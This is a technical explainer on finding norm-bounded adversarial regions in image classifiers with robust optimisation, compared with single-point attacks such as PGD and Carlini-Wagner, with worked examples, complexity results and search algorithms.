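# Finding norm-bounded adversarial regions with robust optimisation, and how this differs from finding single adversarial examples

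## Adversarial points, adversarial regions and robust optimisation

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a barely perceptible change to a photograph could switch an image classifier's answer to almost anything they chose. Most work since then has looked for such inputs one at a time. A smaller body of work looks for adversarial regions, neighbourhoods in which every input gets the wrong label. Finding them is a problem in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions that must work even in the worst case.

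Some notation first. A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. Write Zᵢ(x) for the score of class i; the literature calls these scores logits. The model's label is the class with the highest score. A tester starts from a clean input x₀, which the model classifies correctly, and picks a wrong class t as the target. The margin

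m(x) = Zₜ(x) − (the largest Zᵢ(x) among the other classes)

is positive when the model labels x as t and negative when another class wins. It is zero on the decision boundary, where t ties for first place.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single coordinate. A change can be smaller than another under one norm and larger under the other. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 under both. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede that no such measure matches what people see, and they use these norms mainly because earlier work did.

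The attack budget ε is the largest distance from x₀ that the tester allows. All inputs within that distance form the ε-ball, which under L∞ is really a cube, and any input in it that the model misclassifies is an adversarial point. If the ball contains none, the model is ε-locally robust at x₀, in the definition that Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*

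### Two ways to find an adversarial point

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. One looks for the worst error within a fixed perturbation budget, while the other looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any error. The split reflects a trade-off, since a more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation.

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD needs a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct label y. The tester then proceeds as follows.

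1. Start at a random point in the ε-ball around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull back any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat until the loss levels off, then start again from another random point and keep the best result.

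Steps 2 to 4 apply the update x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))), where Π is the projection. The update uses the gradient's sign because the perturbation is bounded in the L∞ norm. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, show that if the loss is treated as linear near x₀, it rises most within an L∞ ball when every coordinate moves by the full allowance in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under L2, the step follows the gradient itself. A tester targeting a particular class can increase the margin m(x) instead of the loss.

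PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, though isolated higher maxima could still exist. The maxima lay far apart, but the loss along the straight line between two of them stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests that adversarial points may form larger regions, but high loss along a line does not show that every point in a ball is misclassified.

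The other family solves the minimum-distance problem:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to the model labelling x as t, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues posed it in this form, found it too hard to solve exactly, and replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner built a stronger attack by basing the penalty on the margin. Their L2 attack minimises ‖x − x₀‖² + c · max(−m(x), −κ), where c sets the weight of the penalty and κ the margin at which the penalty stops falling. For a given c, they run gradient descent on the sum. If the result is adversarial they try a smaller c, otherwise a larger one, and they keep the closest adversarial example they find. With κ = 0, their usual setting, the penalty reaches zero as soon as the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class. This extra work gives an answer for all budgets at once. *Fast Minimum-norm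 Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out this advantage of minimum-norm attacks in general, since once the tester knows the smallest distance at which the model fails, any larger budget is enough.

Gradient descent can miss the nearest adversarial point, but there is an exact method for small networks built from ReLUs, units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write the weighted sum as a − s, with a and s both at least zero, and add an on/off variable z. Setting z = 1 forces a to zero, and z = 0 forces s to zero, so a always equals the unit's output. Doing this for every unit turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weights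 are constants and the pixels are the unknowns. A general-purpose solver searches the on/off patterns, discards those that cannot improve on the best input found so far, and stops when it has proved that no closer adversarial point exists.

Their set-up differs from the plain problem in minimising the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, and in requiring the wrong digit to score at least 20% above every other. On MNIST, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. With 24 hidden units, an ordinary notebook computer solved every case, in 0.6 seconds on average. With 70 hidden units, it solved only 67% of the cases within five minutes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, tightened the formulation enough to verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and an L∞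 budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial point for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest.

### Why one point may not be enough

The exact nearest adversarial point is fragile because it lies on the decision boundary, where some arbitrarily small move restores the correct label. If its margin were positive, then because scores vary continuously with the input, the tester could move slightly closer to x₀ and keep the wrong label, so the point would not be the nearest. The 20% rule of Fischetti and Jo gives some protection, but it is measured in score, not distance. To convert score into distance, the tester needs a bound on how fast the margin can fall. If it falls by at most K per unit of distance, a margin of m(x) guarantees that the wrong label persists out to a distance of m(x)/K from x. Without such a bound, a small move may restore the correct label even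 when the margin is large.

Saving an adversarial image to a file can be enough to make it fail, because attacks usually treat pixels as real numbers, while image files hold whole values from 0 to 255. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) counted how many adversarial images survived this conversion, with each tool at its default settings. The success rate fell from 100% to 10% for the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, and from 100% to 23% for DeepFool, another attack that seeks small changes. MIPVerify, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, fell from 42% to 0% on its demonstration inputs. BIM, a close relative of PGD that moves in whole pixel values, kept all its adversarial images. The tools ran on different models and data, all now old, so the results show how conversion affected each tool but don't allow a fair comparison between tools.

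Carlini and Wagner had anticipated this problem. They round the image and, if the attack then fails, change one pixel value at a time until it works again, which always succeeded in their tests. But this repair only works for disturbances that the tester can see and correct. Sensor noise, or a change of brightness when someone photographs a printout, occurs when the tester can no longer change the input.

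The alternative is to search for an adversarial region from the start. This is a connected set of inputs, here a norm ball or a box, all of which the model misclassifies. Its radius ρ is the distance one can move from the centre in any direction without leaving the region, and when ρ = 0 the region is a single adversarial point. Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a step, or 1/510, so the centre of any L∞ region with a radius of at least 1/510 stays adversarial after rounding, without repair. Some small disturbances are large in norm, however, such as shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which can change individual pixel values greatly. For these, *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes regions by the amount of movement instead of by pixel values.

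They also define a region as adversarial only if someone can formally prove that it contains nothing but adversarial examples. The model may misclassify every point in a region without anyone having proved it. Running the model once is enough to check a single point, but a ball contains infinitely many points, so sampling cannot check them all.

The same need arises outside security. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, which is again a minimum-distance problem. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, object that the applicant may be unable to match such an exact target. Someone advised to earn $50,000 might be refused again at $50,100. The paper proposes giving the applicant a range instead, such as any salary between $50,000 and $54,200.

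### Decisions that must hold for every disturbance

A traveller has 60 minutes to catch a train, and the drive to the station normally takes 40. Let x be the number of minutes she can wait before leaving home.

Ordinary problem: make x as large as possible with x + 40 ≤ 60. The answer is 20.

An example of a robust optimisation problem is to make x as large as possible while keeping x + t ≤ 60 for every t from 40 to 55. The answer is 5.

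The interval from 40 to 55 is the uncertainty set, the disturbances against which the decision must hold. Robust optimisation ignores how likely each drive time is, so a 55-minute drive counts in full even if it happens once a year. The set needs limits because, as Shaham and colleagues point out, no solution can behave well under arbitrary disturbances. Here the infinitely many conditions, one for each drive time t, reduce to the one at t = 55. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, count manageable reformulations among the main attractions of the approach. The worst case for a neural network is seldom this easy to identify.

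Now suppose that the drive always takes 40 minutes but the traveller leaves up to three minutes earlier or later than she planned. She needs x + s + 40 ≤ 60 for every s between −3 and 3, so she should plan on 17. The disturbance now affects her decision. *Global minimization of a minimum of a finite collection of functions* (2024) studies this kind of problem, in which someone chooses a vector u but u plus an error takes effect, and calls such errors "implementation errors". Region search has the same structure. The tester chooses x, the model receives x + s, and the model's label must be wrong for every s in the uncertainty set ‖s‖ ≤ ρ.

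### Adversarial training is a different problem

Readers who know robust optimisation from deep learning have probably met it in adversarial training, where developers train a model on attacked versions of its own training data. Shaham and colleagues derived that practice from robust optimisation, and Mądry and colleagues made the formulation standard. The association persists in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning with a section titled "Robust Optimization and Attacks". Adversarial training and the search for adversarial regions are easy to confuse because both nest one optimisation inside another and both involve a small change to an input.

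| | Adversarial training | Region search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | the model's weights θ | the input x |
| Disturbance | a change δ to each training input | a further change s to the chosen input |
| Held fixed | the training data | the weights, x₀ and the target class t |
| Formula | min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] | max over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε of [ min over ‖s‖ ≤ ρ of m(x + s) ] |
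| Success | the right label all around each training input | the wrong label all around x |

The ε-ball has a different role in each column. In training, it is the uncertainty set, and the developer must prepare the model for every input in it. In region search, it is the set of centres the tester can choose from, and the uncertainty set is a second ball, of radius ρ, around the chosen centre. The inner problem in training is an attack on the model, whereas in region search it looks for an input near the candidate x that the model does not label as t. The smallest margin it can find is the worst-case margin of x. Setting ρ = 0 removes the inner problem and leaves an ordinary PGD attack on the margin.

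A positive worst-case margin means that the model gives the label t everywhere within ρ of x. By the definition of Mangal and colleagues, the model is then ρ-locally robust at x, even though t is the wrong label. This is why Dimitrov and colleagues can certify their regions with existing verifiers, which are programs that prove a model's answer stays the same throughout a set of inputs. Solving the inner problem with gradient steps gives no such proof. If those steps miss the worst disturbance, an adversarially trained model will look more robust than it is, and a claimed region will look larger than it is.

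## Choosing the norms, the radii and the shape of the region

Before searching for an adversarial region, a tester must decide which quantities to fix and which one to optimise. The three common choices can lead to different regions on the same model.

Problem A is to find the nearest region. The tester fixes ρ and looks for the closest centre whose whole ρ-ball is adversarial:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to m(x + s) ≥ 0 for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ.

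Maragno and colleagues pose their search for counterfactual explanations this way. It suits a tester who knows how large the disturbances will be and wants to find how far an attack must move the input to withstand them. Problem A may have no solution, even when adversarial points are easy to find. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf study the advice that tells rejected applicants what to change. They prove it is possible that every applicant has some change that leads to approval, but none has a change that would still work if their data contained a small error.

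Problem B is the region search from the comparison with adversarial training, which looks for the best worst-case margin within a fixed budget:

maximise over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε the value of [ min over ‖s‖ ≤ ρ of m(x + s) ].

This problem always has an answer. If the best value is negative, its magnitude measures how far the most promising centre falls short. Problem B fits ordinary robustness tests, which report results at a fixed ε, so the tester can compare its result with that of a PGD attack at the same ε.

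Problem C is to find the largest region, usually within a budget. It suits a tester who wants to capture as many failures as possible in one description, as Dimitrov and colleagues do. For balls, the tester can solve it by repeating problem B with increasing ρ until the best worst-case margin drops to zero. Other shapes need a separate measure of size, and the choice of measure matters a great deal, as the comparison of shapes below shows.

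Setting ρ = 0 turns problem A into the minimum-distance problem of Carlini and Wagner, and problem B into an ordinary PGD attack. Problem C has no such special case because the tester maximises ρ.

### A linear model worked in full

For example, a model with two classes and two input coordinates might have the margin m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. The clean input x₀ = (0, 0) has margin −10, and the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10.

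Under L2, the margin rises fastest in the direction of the vector (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Each unit of distance in that direction adds 5 to the margin, so the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 10/5 = 2.

With ρ = 0.5, the worst disturbance points straight back towards x₀ and lowers the margin by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The centre therefore needs a margin of at least 2.5, which means 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 12.5. The nearest such centre is (1.5, 2.0), at a distance of 2.5 from x₀. The disc around it touches the boundary at (1.2, 1.6), where the point attack ended. The two classes tie there, so the centre has to move slightly further from x₀ if every point in the disc must be strictly misclassified.

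The same reasoning works for any linear margin m(x) = w·x + b and any norm. Define the dual norm ‖w‖* as the largest value that w·s can take when ‖s‖ ≤ 1. The worst disturbance of size ρ then lowers the margin by ρ‖w‖*, and the infinitely many conditions of problem A reduce to one:

m(x) ≥ ρ‖w‖*.

Moving the centre by a distance d raises the margin by at most d‖w‖*. If the tester uses the same norm for the distance and the region, the nearest centre lies at

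(−m(x₀) + ρ‖w‖*) / ‖w‖* = −m(x₀)/‖w‖* + ρ.

The L2 norm is its own dual, while the dual of L∞ is the L1 norm, because the most effective s follows the signs of the weights, as a PGD step follows the signs of the gradient. Here the L1 norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the nearest point is at an L∞ distance of 10/7, and the nearest centre at 10/7 + 0.5. If the region is an L∞ box but the tester measures distance in L2, the radius can't simply be added to the distance. The centre must be past the boundary by a margin of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 for the whole box to be adversarial. Each unit of L2 distance changes the margin by at most 5, so the nearest centre is at an L2 distance of (10 + 3.5)/5 = 2.7.

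| Distance | Region, ρ = 0.5 | Nearest point | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 ball | (1.2, 1.6), distance 2 | (1.5, 2.0), distance 2.5 |
| L∞ | L∞ box | (1.43, 1.43), distance 1.43 | (1.93, 1.93), distance 1.93 |
| L2 | L∞ box | (1.2, 1.6), distance 2 | (1.62, 2.16), distance 2.7 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, the robust search is the same as an ordinary search with a higher acceptance threshold. When they attacked their own solutions, the smallest perturbation that invalidated one was always just larger than the intended radius. The solutions therefore stayed valid throughout their regions and were no further from the original input than necessary.

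### What curvature changes

On a two-class linear model, then, region search only moves the same point further along the same line. It becomes a different problem from finding a single adversarial example when the decision boundary is curved or, as in a ReLU network, made of flat pieces that meet at corners.

Suppose the model in the example also misclassifies a small disc of radius 0.3 centred on (−1.5, 0). A point attack under L2 now finds (−1.2, 0), at a distance of 1.2. The disc can hold a region with ρ = 0.3, centred at a distance of 1.5. It is too small for a region with ρ = 0.5, so the nearest region of that size is still the one at (1.5, 2.0), in a different direction from the nearest adversarial point.

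As ρ passes 0.3 in this example, the distance to the nearest centre jumps from 1.5 to 2.3. Maragno and colleagues found similar jumps in a decision tree trained on diabetes data. Averaged over 20 cases, the distance rose with ρ and jumped at around ρ = 0.06. They attribute this jump to the solution moving to a different leaf of the tree.

Let d be the distance from x₀ to the nearest adversarial point. If the tester uses one norm throughout, the centre of an adversarial region of radius ρ must be at least d + ρ from x₀, because otherwise the region would contain an adversarial point closer than d. In the linear model, the nearest such centre is exactly d + ρ away. With the extra disc, the bound for ρ = 0.5 is 1.7 and the true distance is 2.5, so the shape of the boundary adds 0.8.

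### When the region sticks out of the budget

With a budget of ε = 2.5, the centre (1.5, 2.0) is allowed, but the far side of its disc reaches (1.8, 2.4), at a distance of 3. A centre inside the budget can thus have a region that is partly outside it. The whole ball fits only if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε − ρ,

which in this example requires a budget of at least 3. For any model, combining this condition with the earlier bound gives ε ≥ d + 2ρ.

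Whether the whole ball has to fit within the budget depends on where the disturbance comes from. If an attacker submits x and a camera then adds noise, it's reasonable to apply the budget to x alone. But someone who claims to have found a region "within ε of the clean input" must keep the whole region within that distance. Problem B as stated restricts only the centre, so a tester making this stronger claim should replace ε with ε − ρ.

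Even the weaker version needs a budget larger than ρ. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) points out that otherwise no solution exists, because every candidate ball contains x₀, which has the right label.

Mixing norms makes it easier to misjudge whether a region fits its budget, because the corners of an L∞ box are much further from its centre in L2 distance than the box's radius. In one experiment, Dimitrov and colleagues needed an input within an L2 budget, so they took the midpoint of their box and projected it back into the budget. The projected point satisfies the budget but may lie outside the box, in which case the proof for the box does not cover it. This problem does not arise with an L∞ budget, because they start with a box fitted around attack samples inside the ε-cube and only shrink it, so the box stays inside the cube.

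### Choosing the radius

Rounding to whole pixel values gives a natural radius of 1/510 under L∞. For random noise, Maragno and colleagues derive the radius ρ from the probability that the noise stays inside the region. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, a 28 × 28 image and a probability of 95%, their formulas give ρ ≈ 29σ for an L2 ball and ρ ≈ 4σ for an L∞ box. With σ = 0.01, these radii are 0.29 and 0.04.

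The box has a smaller radius than the ball, but robustness over the box isn't always easier to achieve. For a linear model that relies on a single pixel, the box requires about a seventh of the margin that the ball requires. If the model weights all 784 pixels equally, the L1 norm of its weight vector w is 28 times the L2 norm, and the box requires almost four times as much margin as the ball.

Both radii are conservative, as Maragno and colleagues acknowledge, because an input can stay misclassified even when noise takes it outside the region. On a linear model, the noise changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so a margin of about 1.64σ‖w‖₂ keeps the wrong label 95% of the time. Requiring a full L2 ball raises the necessary margin about 18 times. A tester who only cares about random noise may therefore reject many attacks that would have worked.

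If the tester knows nothing about the disturbance, Maragno and colleagues suggest solving problem A for a range of radii and plotting distance against ρ. The tester can then see how much the distance grows with each increase in radius, and where it jumps.

### Balls, boxes and polyhedra

An L2 ball extends equally far in every direction. A box gives each coordinate its own interval. Maragno and colleagues prefer boxes because they are easy to read, as an applicant can choose any value in each interval without checking the others.

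An L∞ ball is a box with equal sides, so if the boundary is close in the direction of one pixel, every other pixel must have the same narrow range, and the region is smaller than it needs to be. Dimitrov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shrank all sides of a starting box by the same amount until a verifier could prove the result adversarial. For their larger MNIST network, this succeeded on 15 of 29 attempts, and the median region held about 10⁹ images. Adjusting each side separately succeeded on 28 of the 29 and raised the median to about 10¹³⁷ images.

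A polyhedron follows the boundary even more closely because its flat faces can tilt in any direction. Dimitrov and colleagues use extra computing time to build one that contains the box they have already found. For the same network, they put the median size below 10¹⁷³ images, an upper limit they got by counting the images in a box drawn around each polyhedron.

A region can contain many images and still have a radius of zero. Dimitrov and colleagues enlarge their boxes by maximising the sum of the side lengths, which can leave a few pixels fixed while most can vary widely. If 783 pixels can each take ten values and the last pixel can take only one, the box contains 10⁷⁸³ images, but any change to the last pixel gives an image outside the box, so the guaranteed radius is only ρ = 0. Testers who need protection against disturbances should maximise the shortest side instead. The number of images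 is a better objective for describing failures.

### Which wrong label, and which pixel values

The margin m(x) used so far is for a targeted region, where the model must answer t everywhere. For an untargeted region, where any wrong answer counts, the tester replaces m(x) with the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference the margin loss. Every targeted region is also an untargeted one, so dropping the target never moves the nearest region farther away or makes the largest one smaller.

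Untargeted regions are harder to verify than targeted ones. For a targeted region, a verifier can compare the target class t with each other class in turn. An untargeted region may contain some images of a 4 that the model classifies as 9 and others that it classifies as 7, in which case neither wrong class beats the correct one throughout the region. Dimitrov and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each combination of image and target class separately. On one MNIST network, their attack succeeded on 22 images and produced 53 such combinations.

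Valid pixels lie between 0 and 1, but a ρ-ball around a valid image can extend outside this range. One solution is to require every point in the ball to be valid. Under L∞, each pixel of the centre must then lie between ρ and 1 − ρ, so a black background has to become grey whether or not that helps the attack.

The alternative is to ignore disturbances that produce invalid images. Liang and colleagues enforce the pixel limits in point attacks by clipping the input inside the model, and a tester can do the same here by replacing m(x + s) with m(clip(x + s)). Clipping to a range that contains x never increases the size of the disturbance, so the test covers exactly the valid part of the ball. This version suits cameras and image files, which cannot record values outside the range. Anyone reporting ρ should say which version they used, because the same centre can pass one and fail the other.

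### A shortcut through high confidence

A tester can obtain a region without searching over disturbances by using a Lipschitz constant K, which is a bound on how fast the margin m can fall per unit of distance. Since m(x + s) ≥ m(x) − Kρ whenever ‖s‖ ≤ ρ, a margin of at least Kρ at x guarantees a region of radius ρ. The tester can set the confidence parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack to Kρ and run the attack as usual. In the linear example, K is 5 under L2, so ρ = 0.5 needs κ = 2.5, and the best solution is again (1.5, 2.0).

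Maragno and colleagues show that, per unit of L2 distance, a ReLU network's scores change by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any input. The margin is the difference between two scores, so its bound is √2 times larger.

The bound is safe but can be very loose, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same disturbance as much as possible. With three layers of spectral norm 5, K is about 177. A ball with ρ = 0.1 then needs a margin of about 18, and an L∞ box of the same radius on a 28 × 28 image needs a margin of about 495. A network may never produce margins that large, even if it has many adversarial regions.

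High-confidence attacks are still the baseline that region search has to beat. They take little compute, and a tester without a useful K can run the same checks on their results as on any other candidate. If region search finds nothing closer or larger than these attacks do, solving the extra inner problem has brought no benefit.

### Why the nested problem is harder

Running the model once settles any doubt about an adversarial point, whereas checking a region amounts to proving the model robust around its centre.

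Marro and Lombardi prove theorems about this difference for ReLU classifiers with finite-precision inputs. Deciding whether an adversarial point exists within a budget is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether there is a misclassified input whose whole surrounding ball has the same label is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no efficient method can solve every case of this second problem, even if it could solve any NP problem instantly.

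The result came from work on a defence called Counter-Attack, which attacks every incoming input and flags it if a differently labelled one lies nearby. An attacker can only get past this defence by finding an adversarial region. The proof that this is hard uses a network whose input coordinates encode the two sets of true-or-false variables in a logical formula. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The half it lies in sets a variable from the first set, and the quarter within that half sets a variable from the second. The radius is large enough to reach both quarters, but an adversarial ball can never cross the middle because the network gives the correct label at exactly ½. The centre of the ball therefore determines the first set of variables, while the disturbances cover every combination of the second.

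Marro and Lombardi place robust training, even for a single training input, in the same complexity class as region search, so the two are similarly hard in the worst case.

These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. Marro and Lombardi expect the search to be easy in practice when the budget is much larger than the radius. Point attacks also work well, even though the problem they address is NP-complete. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple or standard attacks on each input and compared the smallest distance found with the exact minimum, wherever the solver had found it. On average, the attacks' smallest distance was only 4% above the minimum on MNIST and 2% above it on CIFAR-10.

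Approximation is riskier when finding adversarial regions than when finding single adversarial points, because missing one disturbance can make the claim about the whole region false. A point attack that misses the nearest adversarial point still returns a real one.

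## Searching with gradients and worst-case neighbours

Engineers were solving problems with the structure of region search before adversarial examples had a name. A design that performs best in a computer simulation may perform badly once manufacturing errors shift its dimensions. Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo (2010), in *Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems*, look for a design x whose cost f stays low under every error s with ‖s‖₂ ≤ ρ. They minimise the worst-case cost

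g(x) = max over ‖s‖₂ ≤ ρ of f(x + s),

and need only the values and gradients of f to do so. A tester can apply the method to a classifier by setting f(x) = −m(x), which makes the cost high wherever the target class loses. The worst-case cost is then minus the worst-case margin, and minimising it within the attack budget is problem B.

### Moving away from every bad neighbour

The search repeats the following steps.

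1. Run gradient ascent on f from several starting points in the ρ-ball around the current centre, recording every point on the way.
2. List the bad neighbours, meaning those whose cost is within some tolerance σ of the highest cost found.
3. Find the direction d that makes the largest possible angle with all of them.
4. Move the centre along d, just far enough that no listed neighbour remains inside the new ball.
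5. If no direction leads away from all the bad neighbours, reduce σ and try again. Stop when σ is negligible.

Step 3 is a second-order cone program, a type of problem with a linear objective and limits on the lengths of vectors, which standard solvers handle quickly. If sᵢ is the displacement from the centre to the i-th bad neighbour, the program is

minimise β subject to ‖d‖₂ ≤ 1 and d·sᵢ/‖sᵢ‖₂ ≤ β for every i,

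where β must be slightly below zero. A negative β means that d is more than 90 degrees from every bad neighbour.

If ρ = 1 and two equally bad neighbours are displaced from the centre by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone program returns d = (−1, −1)/√2, at 135 degrees to both. If the second neighbour is at (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the program returns (−0.45, −0.89), at 117 degrees to both. Moving directly away from the first neighbour, in the direction (−1, 0), would lead towards the second and raise the worst-case cost. If the bad neighbours are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71), every direction leads towards at least one of them and the search stops.

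A neighbour at displacement s reaches the edge of the new ball after a step of length

t = d·s + √((d·s)² − ‖s‖₂² + ρ²),

and the search uses the largest such t on its list. For a neighbour already on the edge, t is zero, because any move away from it leaves it outside. The step length therefore comes from bad neighbours in the interior. In the 135-degree example, adding (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) to the list gives a step of 0.26. Bertsimas and colleagues also enforce a minimum step, so that the search can't stall when every listed neighbour is on the edge.

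### When the direction is guaranteed to work

The theorem behind the method requires f to be continuously differentiable, which means that its gradient exists everywhere and changes without jumps. Let s* stand for any disturbance that attains the maximum in g(x). Then d is a descent direction for g at x if and only if, for every s*,

d·s* < 0 and ∇f(x + s*) ≠ 0.

The proof uses Danskin's theorem, which gives the slope of g in direction d as the largest value of d·∇f(x + s*) over all the worst neighbours. At a worst neighbour on the surface of the ball, the gradient has no component along the surface, because otherwise moving that way would lead to a higher cost. The gradient must therefore point straight outwards, in the direction of s*, so d·∇f and d·s* have the same sign. If a worst neighbour is in the interior, its gradient is zero, and the neighbour stays inside the ball after a small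 move of the centre, so g cannot fall.

This argument holds only for a round (L2) ball. At the worst corner of an L∞ box, the components of the gradient only have to match those of s* in sign, so the two vectors can point in different directions. For example, if the gradient at the corner (1, 1) is (10, 1), moving along (1, −2) leads away from the corner but increases the cost function there. For a box, the tester should therefore give the cone program the gradients at the worst neighbours instead of the displacements.

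Bertsimas and colleagues also prove convergence to the global robust optimum when f is convex and its minimisers form a bounded set. The proof requires step lengths that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum, such as 1, ½, ⅓, …, and each inner search must find the true worst neighbours. A cost based on a neural network's margin is not convex, so a tester can expect a local optimum at best.

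Their two-variable test function shows how far apart the ordinary and robust optima can be:

f(x, y) = 2x⁶ − 12.2x⁵ + 21.2x⁴ − 6.4x³ − 4.7x² + 6.2x + y⁶ − 11y⁵ + 43.3y⁴ − 74.8y³ + 56.9y² − 10y − 4.1xy − 0.1x²y² + 0.4xy² + 0.4x²y.

The lowest cost is −20.8, at (2.8, 4.0). Within ρ = 0.5 of that point, the cost reaches about 29, at both (3.3, 4.0) and (2.8, 4.5). These neighbours lie along the two axes from the point, so the first robust step is almost exactly the 135-degree one worked out above. The robust optimum is in a different valley, so a local search that starts from the ordinary optimum may never reach it. Hughes, Goerigk and Wright (2018), in *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty*, put the robust optimum near (−0.18, 0.29), where the cost is −0.65 and the worst-case cost is about 4.3. Compared with the ordinary optimum,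 its cost is about 20 higher when there is no error and about 25 lower in the worst case.

In their larger test, Bertsimas and colleagues optimised a nanophotonic design with 100 variables, which describe the arrangement of objects that scatter electromagnetic waves. The search started from a design that already had good ordinary performance, and it found one with a significantly lower worst-case cost and no meaningful loss of ordinary performance.

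### Inputs with thousands of dimensions

Bertsimas and colleagues recommend n + 1 gradient ascents around each centre for a problem with n variables. Hughes and colleagues estimate that this takes several thousand function evaluations per centre in 100 dimensions. By the same rule, a 28 × 28 greyscale image would need 785 ascents per centre, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph would need more than 150,000.

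The usual replacement alternates between two kinds of gradient step. For L∞ budgets and regions, the inner search repeats

s ← Π_ρ(s − α · sign(∇m(x + s)))

K times to find a neighbour with a low margin, and the outer step then moves the centre to raise the margin at that neighbour:

x ← Π_ε(x + η · sign(∇m(x + s))).

Here α and η are step sizes, and the two projections keep s within ρ of zero and x within ε of x₀. Adversarial training alternates in the same way, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that practitioners generally stop the inner search before it converges. Reverse adversarial perturbation, an attack designed to transfer to other models, alternates similarly on inputs.

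Relying on a single neighbour brings back the problem that the cone program solves. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at one worst-case example is enough to reduce the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step along that gradient increases the loss, however small the learning rate. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, there can be several worst-case examples, and making a model less sensitive to one does not make it less sensitive to the rest. Latorre and colleagues therefore propose a direction that takes several into account. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because they found that ordinary PGD training still worked better than their method on ReLU networks with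 batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values.

A tester can still use the cone program when the input is large. Its solution is the reverse of the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the unit displacements sᵢ/‖sᵢ‖₂. With ten bad neighbours, that means choosing ten weights, whether the image has a hundred pixels or a million. Finding the neighbours takes most of the computation. A sensible compromise is to run the inner search from a few random starts, keep the worst neighbour from each, and solve the small program. This adds almost no computation beyond the restarts, which a careful tester would run anyway.

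### Functions without gradients

For black-box models that return scores but no gradients, Hughes and colleagues propose a global search that places each new centre as far as possible from all the bad points found so far.

Let τ be the lowest worst-case cost found so far. Any evaluated point with a cost of τ or more is a bad point, and a ρ-ball containing one cannot improve on the current best. The search therefore finds the largest sphere that contains no bad points, moves to its centre and samples the ρ-ball there. If a sample has a cost above τ, the search rejects that centre immediately. Otherwise, the centre becomes the new best and τ falls, so some earlier points become bad. The search ends when no empty sphere has a radius above ρ, or when it runs out of evaluations.

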